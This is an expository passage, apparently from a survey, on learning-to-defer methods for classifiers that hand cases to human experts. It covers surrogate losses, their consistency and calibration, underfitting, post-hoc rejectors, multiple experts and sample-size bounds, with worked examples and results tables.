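
The inconsistency of α = 0 also did little harm here. The expert applied a fixed rule to inputs whose classes usually overlap very little, so the input almost determines whether she is right. At α = 0, the system decides optimally when she is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. In the first case the labels have no weight, so it defers. In the second, deferral has no weight, so it predicts the most likely label.

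### How much staged learning can lose

Charusaie and colleagues put bounds on the advantage of joint over staged learning for tasks with two labels. They measure the size of a hypothesis class by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane, this number is 3. Writing d(H) for the VC dimension of the classifier's class and d(R) for that of the rejector's class, they proved that

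> 1/(d(H) + 1) ≤ gap ≤ d(R)/d(H)

The gap is the system loss of staged learning minus that of joint learning, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. It is defined for the worst combination of data and expert, but for the most favourable pair of classes with the given VC dimensions. If d(H) is 1,000 and d(R) is 100, this gap is between about 0.1 and 10 percentage points.

The proof of the lower bound uses a small set of points that the classifier can't label perfectly. In the plane, these can be the four corners of a square with alternating labels, because a straight line can get any three of them right but not all four. Suppose the corners are almost equally common, and the expert is right on every corner except the rarest. Staged learning chooses a classifier that mislabels the rarest corner, because this minimizes the classifier's error. The expert is wrong there too, so no rejector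 can help, and the system errs on almost a quarter of the cases. Joint learning chooses a classifier that mislabels a different corner, defers that corner to the expert and makes no errors. The gap is therefore close to 1/4, which is 1/(d(H) + 1).

The upper bound comes from an unusual pair of classes. The classifier labels every input 0 except for a list of at most d(H) points, and the rejector defers at most d(R) points. Staged learning may fill up to d(R) places on the classifier's list with points that the rejector then defers. Joint learning can give those places to other points, but these are no more valuable than the points already on the list. The d(R) least valuable of d(H) points can account for at most d(R)/d(H) of the cases, so joint learning can't save more than that.

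Charusaie and colleagues conclude that a richer classifier class makes the gap smaller. The upper bound supports this only for the most favourable classes, such as classifiers that memorise a list of exceptions, which have little in common with neural networks. For a given network, the worst-case gap could be larger than d(R)/d(H). The bound is also uninformative when the rejector's class is as rich as the classifier's, since no gap can exceed 1. Even when the gap is small, the system may still need the expert. As the researchers point out, a small gap means only that training the classifier may not require knowing how well the expert performs.

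They checked the trend on CIFAR-10 with the simulated expert who is perfect on five classes. The classifier was a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. As they enlarged it while keeping the rejector the same size, the advantage of joint over staged learning shrank, as the theory suggests. However, they used the number of parameters as a rough stand-in for the VC dimension. They also trained the joint system with Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate, tuning α, so the result reflects both capacity and the loss.

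### Realizable consistency

Joint learning with a surrogate may still fail to find the best classifier and rejector in a small class. Mozannar and Sontag therefore adapted an idea from ordinary classification to define a guarantee for restricted classes, called realizable consistency. It covers cases where some classifier and rejector in the class together have zero system loss. A surrogate has realizable consistency if, for all such data and experts, the system loss approaches zero as the surrogate approaches its minimum within the class.

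Neither ordinary consistency nor realizable consistency implies the other. Ordinary consistency covers all data distributions but assumes an unrestricted choice of functions, whereas realizable consistency allows a restricted class of functions but covers only problems that the class can solve perfectly.

The mixture-of-experts loss is realizable-consistent but not consistent. It can defer too readily when labels are uncertain, but not when the class contains a perfect pair. The argument requires a class closed under scaling, which means that multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant gives another model in the class. Linear models and common neural networks satisfy this. As we multiply the scores of a perfect pair by ever larger constants, the probability of choosing the right action approaches 1 on every case and the expected loss approaches zero. Each system error adds at least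 0.34 to the loss. If the system answers and the classifier is wrong, the probability of answering is at least one half and the log loss is at least 0.69. If the system defers and the expert is wrong, the probability of deferring is at least one half. A system with an expected loss near zero therefore makes almost no errors.

Mozannar and Sontag's own loss has consistency but not realizable consistency. Mozannar and colleagues proved this with inputs that fall into four regions, containing 3/8, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 of the cases:

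| Region | Share of cases | True label | Expert | Perfect model | Competing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/8 | A | right | defers | A and deferral tie |
| 2 | 1/4 | B | wrong | B | B |
| 3 | 1/8 | A | wrong | A | random label |
| 4 | 1/4 | C | wrong | C | C |

In this class, each of the four outputs (three labels and deferral) can have a positive score c in only one region and scores zero elsewhere. The model therefore can't use label A in both region 1 and region 3. The perfect model defers in region 1 and uses label A in region 3. The competing model uses label A in region 1, where deferral would have been just as good, so it has to guess in region 3 and errs on about 8% of all cases.

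Mozannar and Sontag's loss is nevertheless lower for the competing model. The loss's first term, −log s_y, penalises a small share for the true label even when the system correctly defers. With natural logarithms, the perfect model's loss is at least 1.22 for every c, while the competing model's loss falls towards 0.69 as c grows. These are expected losses, so more data would not help. The loss favours the same compromise as in the two-group example, even though this model class contains a perfect solution.

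### An exact algorithm and a new surrogate

Mozannar and colleagues extended their hardness result for linear classifiers and rejectors to problems without a perfect solution. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find a linear pair that does clearly better than chance, even when some pair is right on nearly all cases. Their proof uses an expert who is always wrong. Deferring to this expert never helps, so the task becomes fitting one linear classifier to noisy labels, which was already known to be hard.

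Hardness in the worst case doesn't prevent an exact search on moderate data sets. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the search for two labels as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and the objective and constraints are linear. For each training case i, let t_i be 1 if the classifier is wrong, r_i be 1 if the system defers and e_i be 1 if the expert is wrong. The number of system errors is

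> Σ_i [ (1 − r_i) · t_i + r_i · e_i ]

The product of r_i and t_i is not linear, so the program replaces (1 − r_i) · t_i with a new variable φ_i that must be at least 0 and at least t_i − r_i. Minimising the total makes φ_i equal to the original expression, which is 1 if the classifier answers wrongly and 0 otherwise. Further constraints set t_i and r_i according to which side of each boundary the input falls on, assuming that no input lies too close to either boundary.

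For n training cases, the program has 2n yes-or-no variables, and commercial solvers can handle fairly large instances. It can also limit deferrals or require equal error rates between groups. Its running time grows with the training set. An exact minimum on the training cases can still overfit, so Mozannar and colleagues advise careful regularisation.

For larger problems and nonlinear models, they proposed a loss called RealizableSurrogate:

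> L_RS = − 2 log [ s_y(x) + 1{m = y} · s_⊥(x) ]

The sum in brackets is the chance that the system would be right if it chose an action at random according to the shares. It always includes the true label's share. It adds the deferral share, with equal weight, only when the expert is right, so in that case the network can fit the label or defer without penalty. In the four-region example, the perfect model's loss now goes to zero as c grows, while the competing model's loss doesn't.

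The loss has realizable consistency for classes closed under scaling, and the proof is similar to the one for the mixture of experts. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is at least as large as the 0-1 loss. The least obvious case is when the classifier answers wrongly although the expert is right. Some wrong class then has the largest share, so the true label and deferral together have at most two thirds, and the loss is at least −2 log (2/3), or 1.17, which exceeds the 0-1 loss of 1.

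L_RS is not jointly convex in the scores. A convex loss that provably solved every perfectly solvable linear problem would contradict the hardness result. In the researchers' experiments on such problems, gradient descent still reached zero training error, which suggests their random data were much easier than the worst case.

A classifier trained with L_RS may perform poorly on the cases that the system defers. Mozannar and colleagues therefore mix L_RS with ordinary cross-entropy over the labels and choose the proportions using validation data. The classifier then learns from every true label, but the mixed loss no longer has realizable consistency.

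They compared these methods on synthetic and real data. In one synthetic test with 1,000 training cases and some noise in both the labels and the expert's answers, the best possible error was 7.5%. The exact program reached 11.2%, RealizableSurrogate 17.8% and Mozannar and Sontag's loss 21.4%. A wider comparison covered the mixed version of RealizableSurrogate and several earlier methods, including selective prediction, which defers whenever the classifier's own confidence is below a threshold. System accuracy, in per cent, included the following results:

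| Data | RealizableSurrogate | Mozannar and Sontag's loss | Confidence | Selective prediction | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, perfectly solvable | 97.9 | 89.1 | 91.8 | 88.2 | 99.2 |
| Synthetic, noisy | 87.9 | 82.8 | 83.6 | 79.7 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-10, expert perfect on 5 classes | 79.5 | 78.5 | 62.1 | 74.7 | 55.0 |
| CIFAR10H | 96.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.6 | 95.3 |
| Hate speech | 92.4 | 91.3 | 92.1 | 92.6 | 90.7 |
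| ImageNet-16H, noisiest images | 75.5 | 70.7 | 74.3 | 75.6 | 60.4 |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 91.3 | 90.8 | 90.5 | 89.9 | 89.4 |

The synthetic results fit the theory well. The mixture of experts has realizable consistency, and it outperformed RealizableSurrogate when a perfect solution existed. With noise, it performed worst of the methods shown. On CIFAR-10, its 55.0% accuracy equals the expert's expected accuracy, so the system had probably learned to defer on every input.

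The CIFAR-10 results also fit the idea that joint learning matters more for small models. Mozannar and Sontag's loss beat Confidence by 16.4 points with this three-layer network, and by 0.9 points with the 28-layer network in the earlier experiment, which used the same kind of expert. The comparison is rough because the training also differed, and because Confidence did worse with the three-layer network than a method that doesn't model the expert.

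With real people's predictions, the new loss had a much smaller advantage. Across nine such tasks, RealizableSurrogate had the highest accuracy on three and selective prediction on four. On two further chest X-ray tasks, no method beat the human alone. Most of these tasks used features from large pretrained networks, which may have reduced the benefit of joint learning. The people's strengths may also have varied too little, or too unpredictably, for the classifier to specialise around them.

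### Losses with both properties

Mozannar and colleagues couldn't determine whether RealizableSurrogate also has ordinary consistency. Mao, Mohri and Zhong took up the question in 2024 by writing the system loss in a different form:

> 1{m ≠ y} · 1{action ≠ y} + 1{m = y} · 1{action is neither y nor deferral}

If the expert is wrong, only the true label avoids an error. If she is right, deferral avoids it too. They replaced each condition on the action with a decreasing function Ψ of the share for the acceptable actions:

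> 1{m ≠ y} · Ψ(s_y) + 1{m = y} · Ψ(s_y + s_⊥)

With Ψ(t) = −log t, this is RealizableSurrogate apart from the factor of 2. They proved realizable consistency for any class closed under scaling if Ψ never increases, is positive at 2/3, and goes to zero as t approaches 1. They also proved that the logarithmic version has ordinary consistency when the cost of deferral is the expert's error.

The consistency proof assumes the expert's prediction is a fixed function of the input, so two identical X-rays would always get the same reading. When the expert has information beyond the image, the logarithmic version can choose wrongly.

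Suppose the three labels have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the radiologist is right 65% of the time whichever label is true. The system should defer, because its best guess would be right only 60% of the time. But the expected loss is lowest when the system assigns a share of about 0.41 to the first label and 0.38 to deferral, so it classifies the case itself. It defers only if she is right more than about 66% of the time. This happens because a label's share can lower the loss whether or not she is right, while deferral's share lowers it only when she is right.

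The choice Ψ(t) = 1 − t avoids this. Writing η_i for the probability of label i and q for the probability that the expert is right, the expected loss at one input is

> 1 − (η_1 · s_1 + … + η_K · s_K + q · s_⊥)

This is lowest when the action most likely to be right has the entire share, which is the optimal rule for any expert. Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved both kinds of consistency for this version with general deferral costs, including a charge for each call. With K classes, the system loss exceeds its minimum by at most K + 1 times the amount by which the surrogate loss exceeds its own minimum. With three classes, a surrogate loss within 0.0125 of its minimum therefore guarantees a system loss within 0.05 of its minimum.

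This loss isn't convex, however, and can be slow to train. When the expert is wrong, its slope contains the factor s_y · (1 − s_y), so gradient descent hardly corrects a case where the true label has a tiny share. A compromise is Ψ(t) = (1 − t^q)/q, where q is now a setting between 0 and 1. It lies between the logarithm and 1 − t, but its consistency proof again covers only experts who are fixed functions of the input.

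In tests on three data sets with human predictions, these differences hardly affected accuracy. On CIFAR10H, average accuracy over three runs was 96.80% for the compromise with q = 0.7, 96.57% for 1 − t, 96.63% for RealizableSurrogate, and 96.27% for Mozannar and Sontag's loss. Another loss, which has ordinary but not realizable consistency, reached 96.75%. On hate speech and COMPAS, the best and worst methods were less than one point apart. With so few runs, such small gaps in accuracy don't show that having both properties helps on real data.

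Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the approach to several experts. Their proof of realizable consistency then also requires Ψ to approach 1 as the share approaches 0, which rules out the logarithm. With two experts who are both right on a case, the loss is

> Ψ(s_y + s_1) + Ψ(s_y + s_2) − Ψ(s_y)

where s_1 and s_2 are the shares for deferring to each of them. With the logarithm, the last term can push the loss down without limit as the true label's share shrinks. The version with 1 − t has no such problem, and Mao and colleagues proved both properties for it. On four image data sets with two simulated experts, its accuracy was between 0.2 and 0.5 points above the best earlier method, averaged over five runs. It also used the experts far more. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, its classifier answered 27% of the cases, against 65% and 79% for the two earlier methods.

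They also studied the case where the classifier is fixed and only the rejector is trained. With one expert, a logistic loss weighted by the errors of the classifier and the expert has both properties. With more experts, the proof of realizable consistency assumes that at most one predictor, whether the classifier or an expert, is right on any case. This is unlikely in practice, because most competent experts will be right on the easy cases. The guarantee also takes the classifier as given, so training the rejector this way can't recover what staged learning lost by fitting the classifier without regard to the expert.

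Few real problems have a perfect solution, so Mao and colleagues also studied data with little noise, where the best action is usually clearly better than the next best. On such data, the system loss can approach its minimum faster than the usual square-root bounds guarantee. But this result assumes that the hypothesis class can match the best possible rule. In most uses of a small model, the class can neither match that rule nor reach zero loss, so neither the faster bound nor realizable consistency guarantees that training will find the best available pair.

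## Whether the system knows how often the expert is right

To decide whether to defer, a system only needs to determine whether the classifier or the expert is more likely to be right. It can do this correctly even when its estimate of the expert's accuracy is far off. Suppose the classifier is right on 60% of certain images and the radiologist on 70%. A system that estimates her accuracy at 99% will defer on these images, and so will one that estimates it at 70%. The error matters if the hospital wants to know the risk on a deferred case, or wants to save her time by deferring only when she is at least 15 percentage points more accurate than the classifier. The first system would then still defer on these images, although her actual advantage is only 10 points.

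Write q̂(x) for the system's estimate of the probability that the expert is right on input x. The estimate is calibrated if, for every value v,

> P(M = Y | q̂(X) = v) = v

Among all the cases where the system estimates a 0.7 probability that the expert is right, she should be right on 70%. The calibration error is the average gap between the estimated probability and the observed frequency, which researchers measure by grouping cases with similar estimates. Calibration alone doesn't make an estimate useful. If she is right on 70% of one half of the images and 50% of the other half, a constant estimate of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the system choose which images to send her.

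### Reading the probability from the softmax

At the minimum of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the deferral share s_⊥ equals q/(1 + q), where q is the expert's true probability of being right. Solving for q gives

> q̂ = s_⊥ / (1 − s_⊥)

In the running example, the deferral share was 0.412, and 0.412/0.588 gives the correct probability of 0.7. But any share above one half gives a probability above 1. For example, a share of 0.6 gives 1.5.

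Verma and Nalisnick (2022) pointed out this flaw in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*. It doesn't contradict the consistency proof, because the share never exceeds one half at the exact minimum. But a trained network only comes near the minimum, and the softmax doesn't keep the share below one half. The margin is also small, since the ideal share for an expert who is right 75% of the time is 0.43. Around that point, the formula roughly triples any small error in the share.

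Verma and Nalisnick trained a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The system's estimate of the probability that the expert was right exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the 10,000 test images. When they rounded these estimates down to 1, the calibration error was 7.58%, and the estimated risk of deferring was zero on all those images.

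Using the deferral share as the probability that the expert is right is worse than converting it first, because even a perfect expert has an ideal share of only one half. In a test with an expert who was perfect on seven classes and guessed on the other three, the share had a calibration error of 37.15%, compared with 3.32% for the converted estimate. Most of the larger error arises because the share is 0.5 too low on the 70% of images where the expert is perfect.

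### The one-vs-all loss

Verma and Nalisnick's remedy is the loss that splits the task into K + 1 yes-or-no problems, one for each class and one for whether the expert is right. The logistic function turns each score into a probability separately:

> u_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−g_i)) for each class i, and v = 1 / (1 + exp(−g_⊥))

The loss adds up the log losses of all K + 1 answers:

> L_OvA = − log u_y − Σ_{i ≠ y} log(1 − u_i) − 1{m = y} · log v − 1{m ≠ y} · log(1 − v)

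To see why it is consistent, average the loss over labels and expert predictions at one input. The part that contains u_i is

> − η_i · log u_i − (1 − η_i) · log(1 − u_i)

where η_i is the probability of label i. Its derivative with respect to the score g_i is u_i − η_i, so it is lowest at u_i = η_i. In the same way, the deferral part is lowest at v = q. The outputs in the running example are therefore 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.7, with no conversion needed. The logistic function is increasing, so comparing scores is the same as comparing these probabilities, and the system follows the optimal rule. Verma and Nalisnick proved this for a wider family of yes-or-no losses, using a general method for splitting a multiclass problem into binary ones.

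In the CIFAR-10 test, the one-vs-all loss cut the calibration error from 7.58% to 3.01%. In a test on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images of skin lesions, the simulated expert was a second network that was given extra facts such as the patient's age. The distance between the distributions of the expert's estimated error and its true error was 8.0 for the one-vs-all loss and 26.7 for the softmax loss. The one-vs-all loss gave similar or better system accuracy on skin lesions, galaxies and hate speech.

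The class outputs no longer have to add up to 1, so away from the minimum of the loss they are not valid class probabilities. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-vs-all classifiers may perform poorly when data are scarce or some classes are very rare.

### A softmax that stays bounded

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, argue that softmax is not the cause of the problem. They proved that the estimate is unbounded for every loss of Charusaie and colleagues' form whose base loss treats all K + 1 outputs alike. A model trained with such a loss learns the class probabilities and q, each divided by 1 + q, and undoing the division can give any positive number. Rounding estimates above 1 down to 1 doesn't fix them, since 1 is still overconfident and the output doesn't show which lower value would be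 right.

Their alternative treats deferral differently from the classes. An ordinary softmax over the K classes gives the class probabilities t_i. The expert's probability is

> v = exp(g_⊥) / [exp(g_⊥) + exp(g_1) + … + exp(g_K) − max_i exp(g_i)]

The loss is − log t_y plus the same yes-or-no log loss for v as before. The subtraction keeps the decision correct. If a is the largest class term, b is the sum of the other class terms and d is the deferral term, then the top class has probability a/(a + b) and the expert has probability v = d/(d + b). The expert's probability is therefore higher exactly when d exceeds a, so the highest score still indicates the best action, and v never exceeds 1.

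Cao and colleagues proved that the loss is consistent. If its expected value is within ε of its minimum, then the system loss and the classifier's own error rate are each within √(2ε) of their minimums. The guarantee for the classifier also covers deferred cases.

They compared four losses, including a symmetric one-vs-all loss that treats deferral like any other class. On CIFAR-100 the simulated expert was right 75% of the time on 60 classes and guessed on the rest. The expert predictions for hate speech and ImageNet-16H came from human annotations. All figures are percentages, and unbounded estimates were cut off at 1:

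| Data and measure | Softmax | Symmetric one-vs-all | One-vs-all | Bounded softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, calibration error | 18.70 | 7.47 | 6.10 | 5.58 |
| CIFAR-100, system error | 24.05 | 25.29 | 22.81 | 22.48 |
| CIFAR-100, coverage | 60.25 | 69.08 | 79.76 | 92.63 |
| Hate speech, calibration error | 3.95 | 1.77 | 1.73 | 1.53 |
| Hate speech, system error | 8.65 | 8.65 | 9.64 | 8.06 |
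| Hate speech, coverage | 70.19 | 69.90 | 77.20 | 81.98 |
| ImageNet-16H, calibration error | 22.92 | 11.68 | 11.57 | 8.13 |
| ImageNet-16H, system error | 15.08 | 15.15 | 14.17 | 12.59 |
| ImageNet-16H, coverage | 26.41 | 23.08 | 21.56 | 39.48 |

The bounded softmax had the best calibration and the lowest system error throughout. But symmetry can't fully explain poor calibration. The symmetric one-vs-all loss also has an unbounded estimate, yet it was almost as well calibrated as Verma and Nalisnick's version on the two data sets with human annotations.

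Cao and colleagues also count the higher coverage as an advantage, but it is one only if the expert's time is costly. When the CIFAR-100 expert was right 94% of the time on her 60 classes, the original softmax loss deferred about 60% of cases and had a slightly lower system error than the bounded version (18.69% against 19.30%).

When the system could defer at most 10% of cases to the 75% expert, its error on CIFAR-100 rose from 24.05% to 42.30% with the original loss. With the bounded softmax, the error stayed at 22.48%, because that system already deferred fewer than 10% of cases. The original loss had evidently trained a classifier that did poorly on the cases the system would otherwise have deferred.

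### How deferral weakens the classifier

This weakness is called underfitting, meaning the classifier fits even its training labels less well than it could. It arises in Mozannar and Sontag's loss because deferral and the true label must split the same total probability. With one expert and no charge, the underfitting is usually tolerable, but a charge c for each call makes it much worse because the charge gives weight to the wrong classes.

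Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, identified this effect in 2022 as hidden label smoothing. Label smoothing is a training technique that deliberately spreads some of the weight over wrong labels. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, worked out how much it shrinks the difference between two labels. At the minimum, the softmax shares of labels 1 and 2 differ by

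> (η_1 − η_2) / [1 + (1 − c) · q + K · c · (1 − q)]

With 100 classes, an expert who is right half the time, and two labels with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the labels' shares differ by 0.2 if there is no charge for deferring. The difference falls to 0.047 with a charge of 0.1 and to 0.014 with a charge of 0.4. The order is still correct, so the loss remains consistent, but a network trained on limited data can easily swap the two labels. Narasimhan and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-100 with a larger network as the expert, and the small network's accuracy on the training images fell markedly as they raised the charge. The one-vs-all loss had the same problem once they extended it to allow for a charge.

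### Fitting the rejector afterwards

One way to protect the classifier is to train it without the penalty for deferring and decide when to defer afterwards. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) note in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that the simplest such rule, a threshold on the classifier's confidence, ignores the errors of the model that receives the case. Narasimhan and colleagues proposed two methods that account for these errors.

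Threshold correction trains a network to estimate the class probabilities with ordinary cross-entropy and the probability that the expert is right, q̂, with a binary log loss. The system then defers when q̂ exceeds the top class probability by at least the charge c. Because the charge isn't used in training, a hospital can change it without retraining. With one expert, the training loss has the same form as the separate-output loss that Montreuil and colleagues later proposed for many experts.

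Rejector training freezes the classifier h and fits a single deferral score r, using the loss

> 1{h(x) ≠ y} · log(1 + e^(−r)) + (c + 1{m ≠ y}) · log(1 + e^r)

Classifier errors push r up, towards deferral, while expert errors and the deferral penalty c push it down. When the loss is minimized, r is positive exactly when the classifier's error probability exceeds the expert's plus c. The method only has to learn whether this condition holds, without estimating either probability.

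Narasimhan and colleagues tested threshold correction and rejector training with experts trained on only some of the classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Both methods beat the joint losses at most deferral rates, especially when few cases went to the expert. When the penalty for deferring was large, the joint losses did clearly worse than the small classifier alone. Threshold correction did slightly better than rejector training on the image data, but worse on synthetic data with a linear model, because the linear model couldn't estimate the class probabilities reliably. Neither method can make up for a poor first-stage classifier.

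Soen and colleagues use another method to build a rejector for a fixed classifier. They reweight the data twice, once towards cases where the classifier does well and once towards cases where the expert does well. A scorer then learns to tell the two weighted data sets apart, which amounts to estimating the ratio of their densities. The system defers where the density of the expert-weighted data is high relative to that of the classifier-weighted data.

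With the 0-1 loss, a correct prediction gets weight 1 and a wrong one gets e^(−1/γ), where γ is the temperature setting. At γ = 0.5, a wrong prediction gets 0.135. The classifier's average weight in the running example is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.135 = 0.654, and the radiologist's is 0.741. The ratio of the classifier's weight to the radiologist's is below 1, so the system defers. If she were right only half the time, her weight would be 0.568 and the system would not defer.

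Soen and colleagues proved consistency for the 0-1 loss, but if deferring carries a penalty, the classifier and the expert need different temperatures. Their main experiments used smoother losses and equal temperatures, so the proof does not cover them. They compared methods on CIFAR-100 and medical images, with clean data, noisy labels, rare classes or a specialised expert. All the methods performed similarly on clean data. In the other settings, the density-ratio losses were usually best or second best at most deferral rates.

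A rival method that directly predicts the difference between the classifier's and the expert's correctness performed better in two settings, but failed badly on tissue images with a specialised expert. The main evidence for density ratios is therefore that they avoid such failures. They also make it possible to change the deferral rate just by moving the threshold.

### Repairing the loss itself

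Liu, Cao and colleagues' 2024 remedy keeps joint training. To decide on deferral, the system only has to compare the expert with the most probable label, so the other labels don't need the extra weight that the charge brings. The new loss gives this weight only to the label that the network currently ranks highest:

> ℓ(y) + c · 1{m ≠ y} · min_i ℓ(i) + (1 − c) · 1{m = y} · ℓ(⊥)

Here ℓ(i) is the base loss when i is the correct answer, and the minimum is taken over the K classes. The label the network scores highest may be wrong early in training, but Liu and colleagues proved that the expected loss reaches its minimum only when that label is a most probable one. In the example with 100 classes and a charge of 0.1, the gap between the two labels' shares rises from 0.047 to 0.233 and no longer depends on the number of classes.

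They tested the change on CIFAR-100 with an expert who was right 94% of the time on half the classes. The figures are system losses times 100, including the charges:

| Base loss | Charge 0.1, before | Charge 0.1, after | Charge 0.4, before | Charge 0.4, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 22.18 | 20.56 | 35.32 | 24.41 |
| One-vs-all | 24.69 | 22.86 | 50.65 | 25.20 |
| Bounded softmax | 22.11 | 21.71 | 35.11 | 23.42 |

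At the higher charge, the repaired bounded softmax answered 97.8% of the cases itself, so most of the gain came from restoring an ordinary good classifier. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, as the formula predicts. In one CIFAR-10 comparison at a charge of 0.1, the repaired softmax loss did no better than the original.

Having several experts causes underfitting even without a penalty for deferring, and this needs a different remedy. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) extended the softmax and one-vs-all losses to several experts by adding a term for each one. Liu and colleagues (2026) instead reward only the highest-scoring expert among those who are right on each case. This replaces the sum of the experts' accuracies in the softmax denominator with the probability that at least one expert is right, which can't exceed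 1.

In a test on ImageNet, increasing the number of simulated dog-breed experts from 4 to 20 raised the one-vs-all system error from 45.77% to 66.56%. With the new rule, the error stayed at about 42%. With eight real human experts on the MiceBone image set, the new rule cut the one-vs-all error from 16.72% to 13.03%.

Montreuil and colleagues analysed a drawback of rewarding a single expert in the softmax version. Training lowers the score of every other expert who was also right, so an expert who gets ahead early can stay ahead permanently, and a rare specialist may never be given a case. In their CIFAR-10 test with 32 overlapping experts, system accuracy was 91.9% with their own method, which uses separate outputs, compared with 88.0% with the one-vs-all loss, 85.9% with the single-expert rule and 78.3% with the bounded softmax.

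The bounded softmax did badly because its expert estimates depend on the class scores, so errors in the estimates for any of the 32 experts also disturb the classifier. The one-vs-all loss performed much better here than on ImageNet, where the experiment used 1,000 classes and a different network, so its weakness with many experts seems to depend on the task.

### When the expert's answers are guesses

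Suppose a model fills in the expert's missing predictions with q̂, its estimate of the probability that she would be right, and this estimate replaces the yes-or-no variable 1{m = y} in Mozannar and Sontag's loss. The derivation of the minimum is the same with q̂ in place of q, so the trained system defers when q̂ is at least as large as the top class probability.

Errors in q̂, the estimated probability that the expert is right, therefore affect the decisions. If the model estimates that a radiologist is right 70% of the time on images where she is right 50% of the time and the classifier 60%, the system defers to her and loses 10 percentage points of accuracy on those images. Adding unannotated images only makes the system follow the wrong estimate more closely. The original softmax loss gave estimates that rounded to 1 for 39.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and an estimate of 1 would send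 every such case to the expert.

Narasimhan and colleagues' analysis of threshold correction limits the damage. If π_i are the estimated class probabilities, the system loss exceeds its minimum by at most

> (1 + c) · E[Σ_i |η_i − π_i|] + 2 · E[|q − q̂|]

If the class probabilities are exact, the factor of 2 is unnecessary. The system then makes a wrong decision only when the top class probability plus the charge lies between q and its estimate q̂, and that decision adds no more than the distance between them to the loss. An estimate that is off by 0.05 on average therefore adds at most 0.05 to the system loss.

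Checking the calibration of q̂, the estimated probability that the expert is right, requires more of the expert's predictions as well as the true labels, and the check is imprecise when there are few predictions. Across 100 annotated cases where q̂ is 0.7, the expert's observed accuracy has a standard error of about 0.046, which is too large to reliably distinguish an expert who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 65% of the time.

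## How many expert predictions are needed

A system can be short of data in two ways. One hospital may have only 2,000 images in all, each with a true label and a reading by its radiologist, which leaves little data to train any part of the system, including the classifier. Another may have 50,000 labelled images, of which its radiologist has read 1,000. This hospital can train a good classifier but has little data on how accurate the radiologist is.

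### Learning whether the expert is right

The system loss and Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate both depend on whether the expert is right, but not on which wrong answer she gives. As Mozannar and Sontag point out, this turns a problem with K possible answers into a yes-or-no problem.

To predict the expert's exact answers, a model must learn how often she gives each of the K answers for each true label. This takes K(K − 1) numbers, even if she treats all images of a class alike. That is 90 numbers for ten classes and 9,900 for 100. Under the same assumption, predicting only whether she is correct takes K numbers, one per class. With two classes, both tasks take two numbers, because a wrong answer can only be the other class.

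An expert's exact answers can also be unpredictable even when it is easy to estimate how often she is right. If a simulated expert guesses at random among ten classes, a model can learn that she is right a tenth of the time, but it can't predict her guess more often than that. Mozannar and Sontag considered training a network to predict such an expert's answers for the mixture-of-experts method, but found that this failed because her random behaviour made the answers too noisy.

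The simplification works only if each annotated case has a true label, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the expert was right. It also requires all errors to be equally serious. If some are worse than others, the system needs data on which ones the expert tends to make.

### A bound for joint learning

Mozannar and Sontag proved a bound on how much joint learning can lose by having only n annotated cases. It covers tasks with two labels and assumes that training finds the classifier ĥ and rejector r̂ with the fewest system errors on those cases. Write (h*, r*) for the best pair in the hypothesis classes H and R, and w for the expert's error rate, P(M ≠ Y). With probability at least 1 − δ,

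> L(ĥ, r̂) ≤ L(h*, r*) + Rad(H, n) + Rad(R, n) + Rad(R, nw/2) + 2·√(log(2/δ)/(2n)) + (w/2)·exp(−nw/8)

Rad stands for Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. A coin toss labels each of n cases +1 or −1, and the function in the class that best fits these labels matches some and misses others. The complexity is the share it matches minus the share it misses, averaged over many rounds of tosses. It is 1 if the class can match any pattern of labels, and near 0 if even its best function hardly beats chance. A class that fits random labels well can also do well on the training cases by chance. For a class with VC dimension d, the complexity is at most √(2d·(1 + log(n/d))/n), which shrinks as n grows.

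Suppose the classifier and the rejector are both straight lines in the plane (d = 3), the expert errs on 5% of cases, and δ is 0.05. The terms that the bound adds to the best possible loss are then:

| Term | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the classifier, Rad(H, n) | 0.52 | 0.074 | 0.009 |
| Choosing the rejector, Rad(R, n) | 0.52 | 0.074 | 0.009 |
| Locating the expert's errors, Rad(R, nw/2) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.049 |
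| An unrepresentative sample, 2·√(log(2/δ)/(2n)) | 0.27 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| Unusually few expert errors, (w/2)·exp(−nw/8) | 0.013 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.32 | 0.54 | 0.07 |

With 100 cases the bound is useless, because it is no lower than 1, the maximum system loss. With 10,000, two thirds of the bound comes from locating the expert's errors. Deferring adds to the system loss only on cases that the expert gets wrong. There are about nw of these, and the proof relies on only half that number. The exponential term, which never exceeds about 1.5/n, covers the small chance that fewer than half of the expected errors appear.

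This bound gives a worse guarantee for a better expert, who makes fewer errors. Fewer errors lower nw/2, which raises Rad(R, nw/2). One would expect the opposite, and *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning* (2024) describes more accurate experts as contributing less to a related bound.

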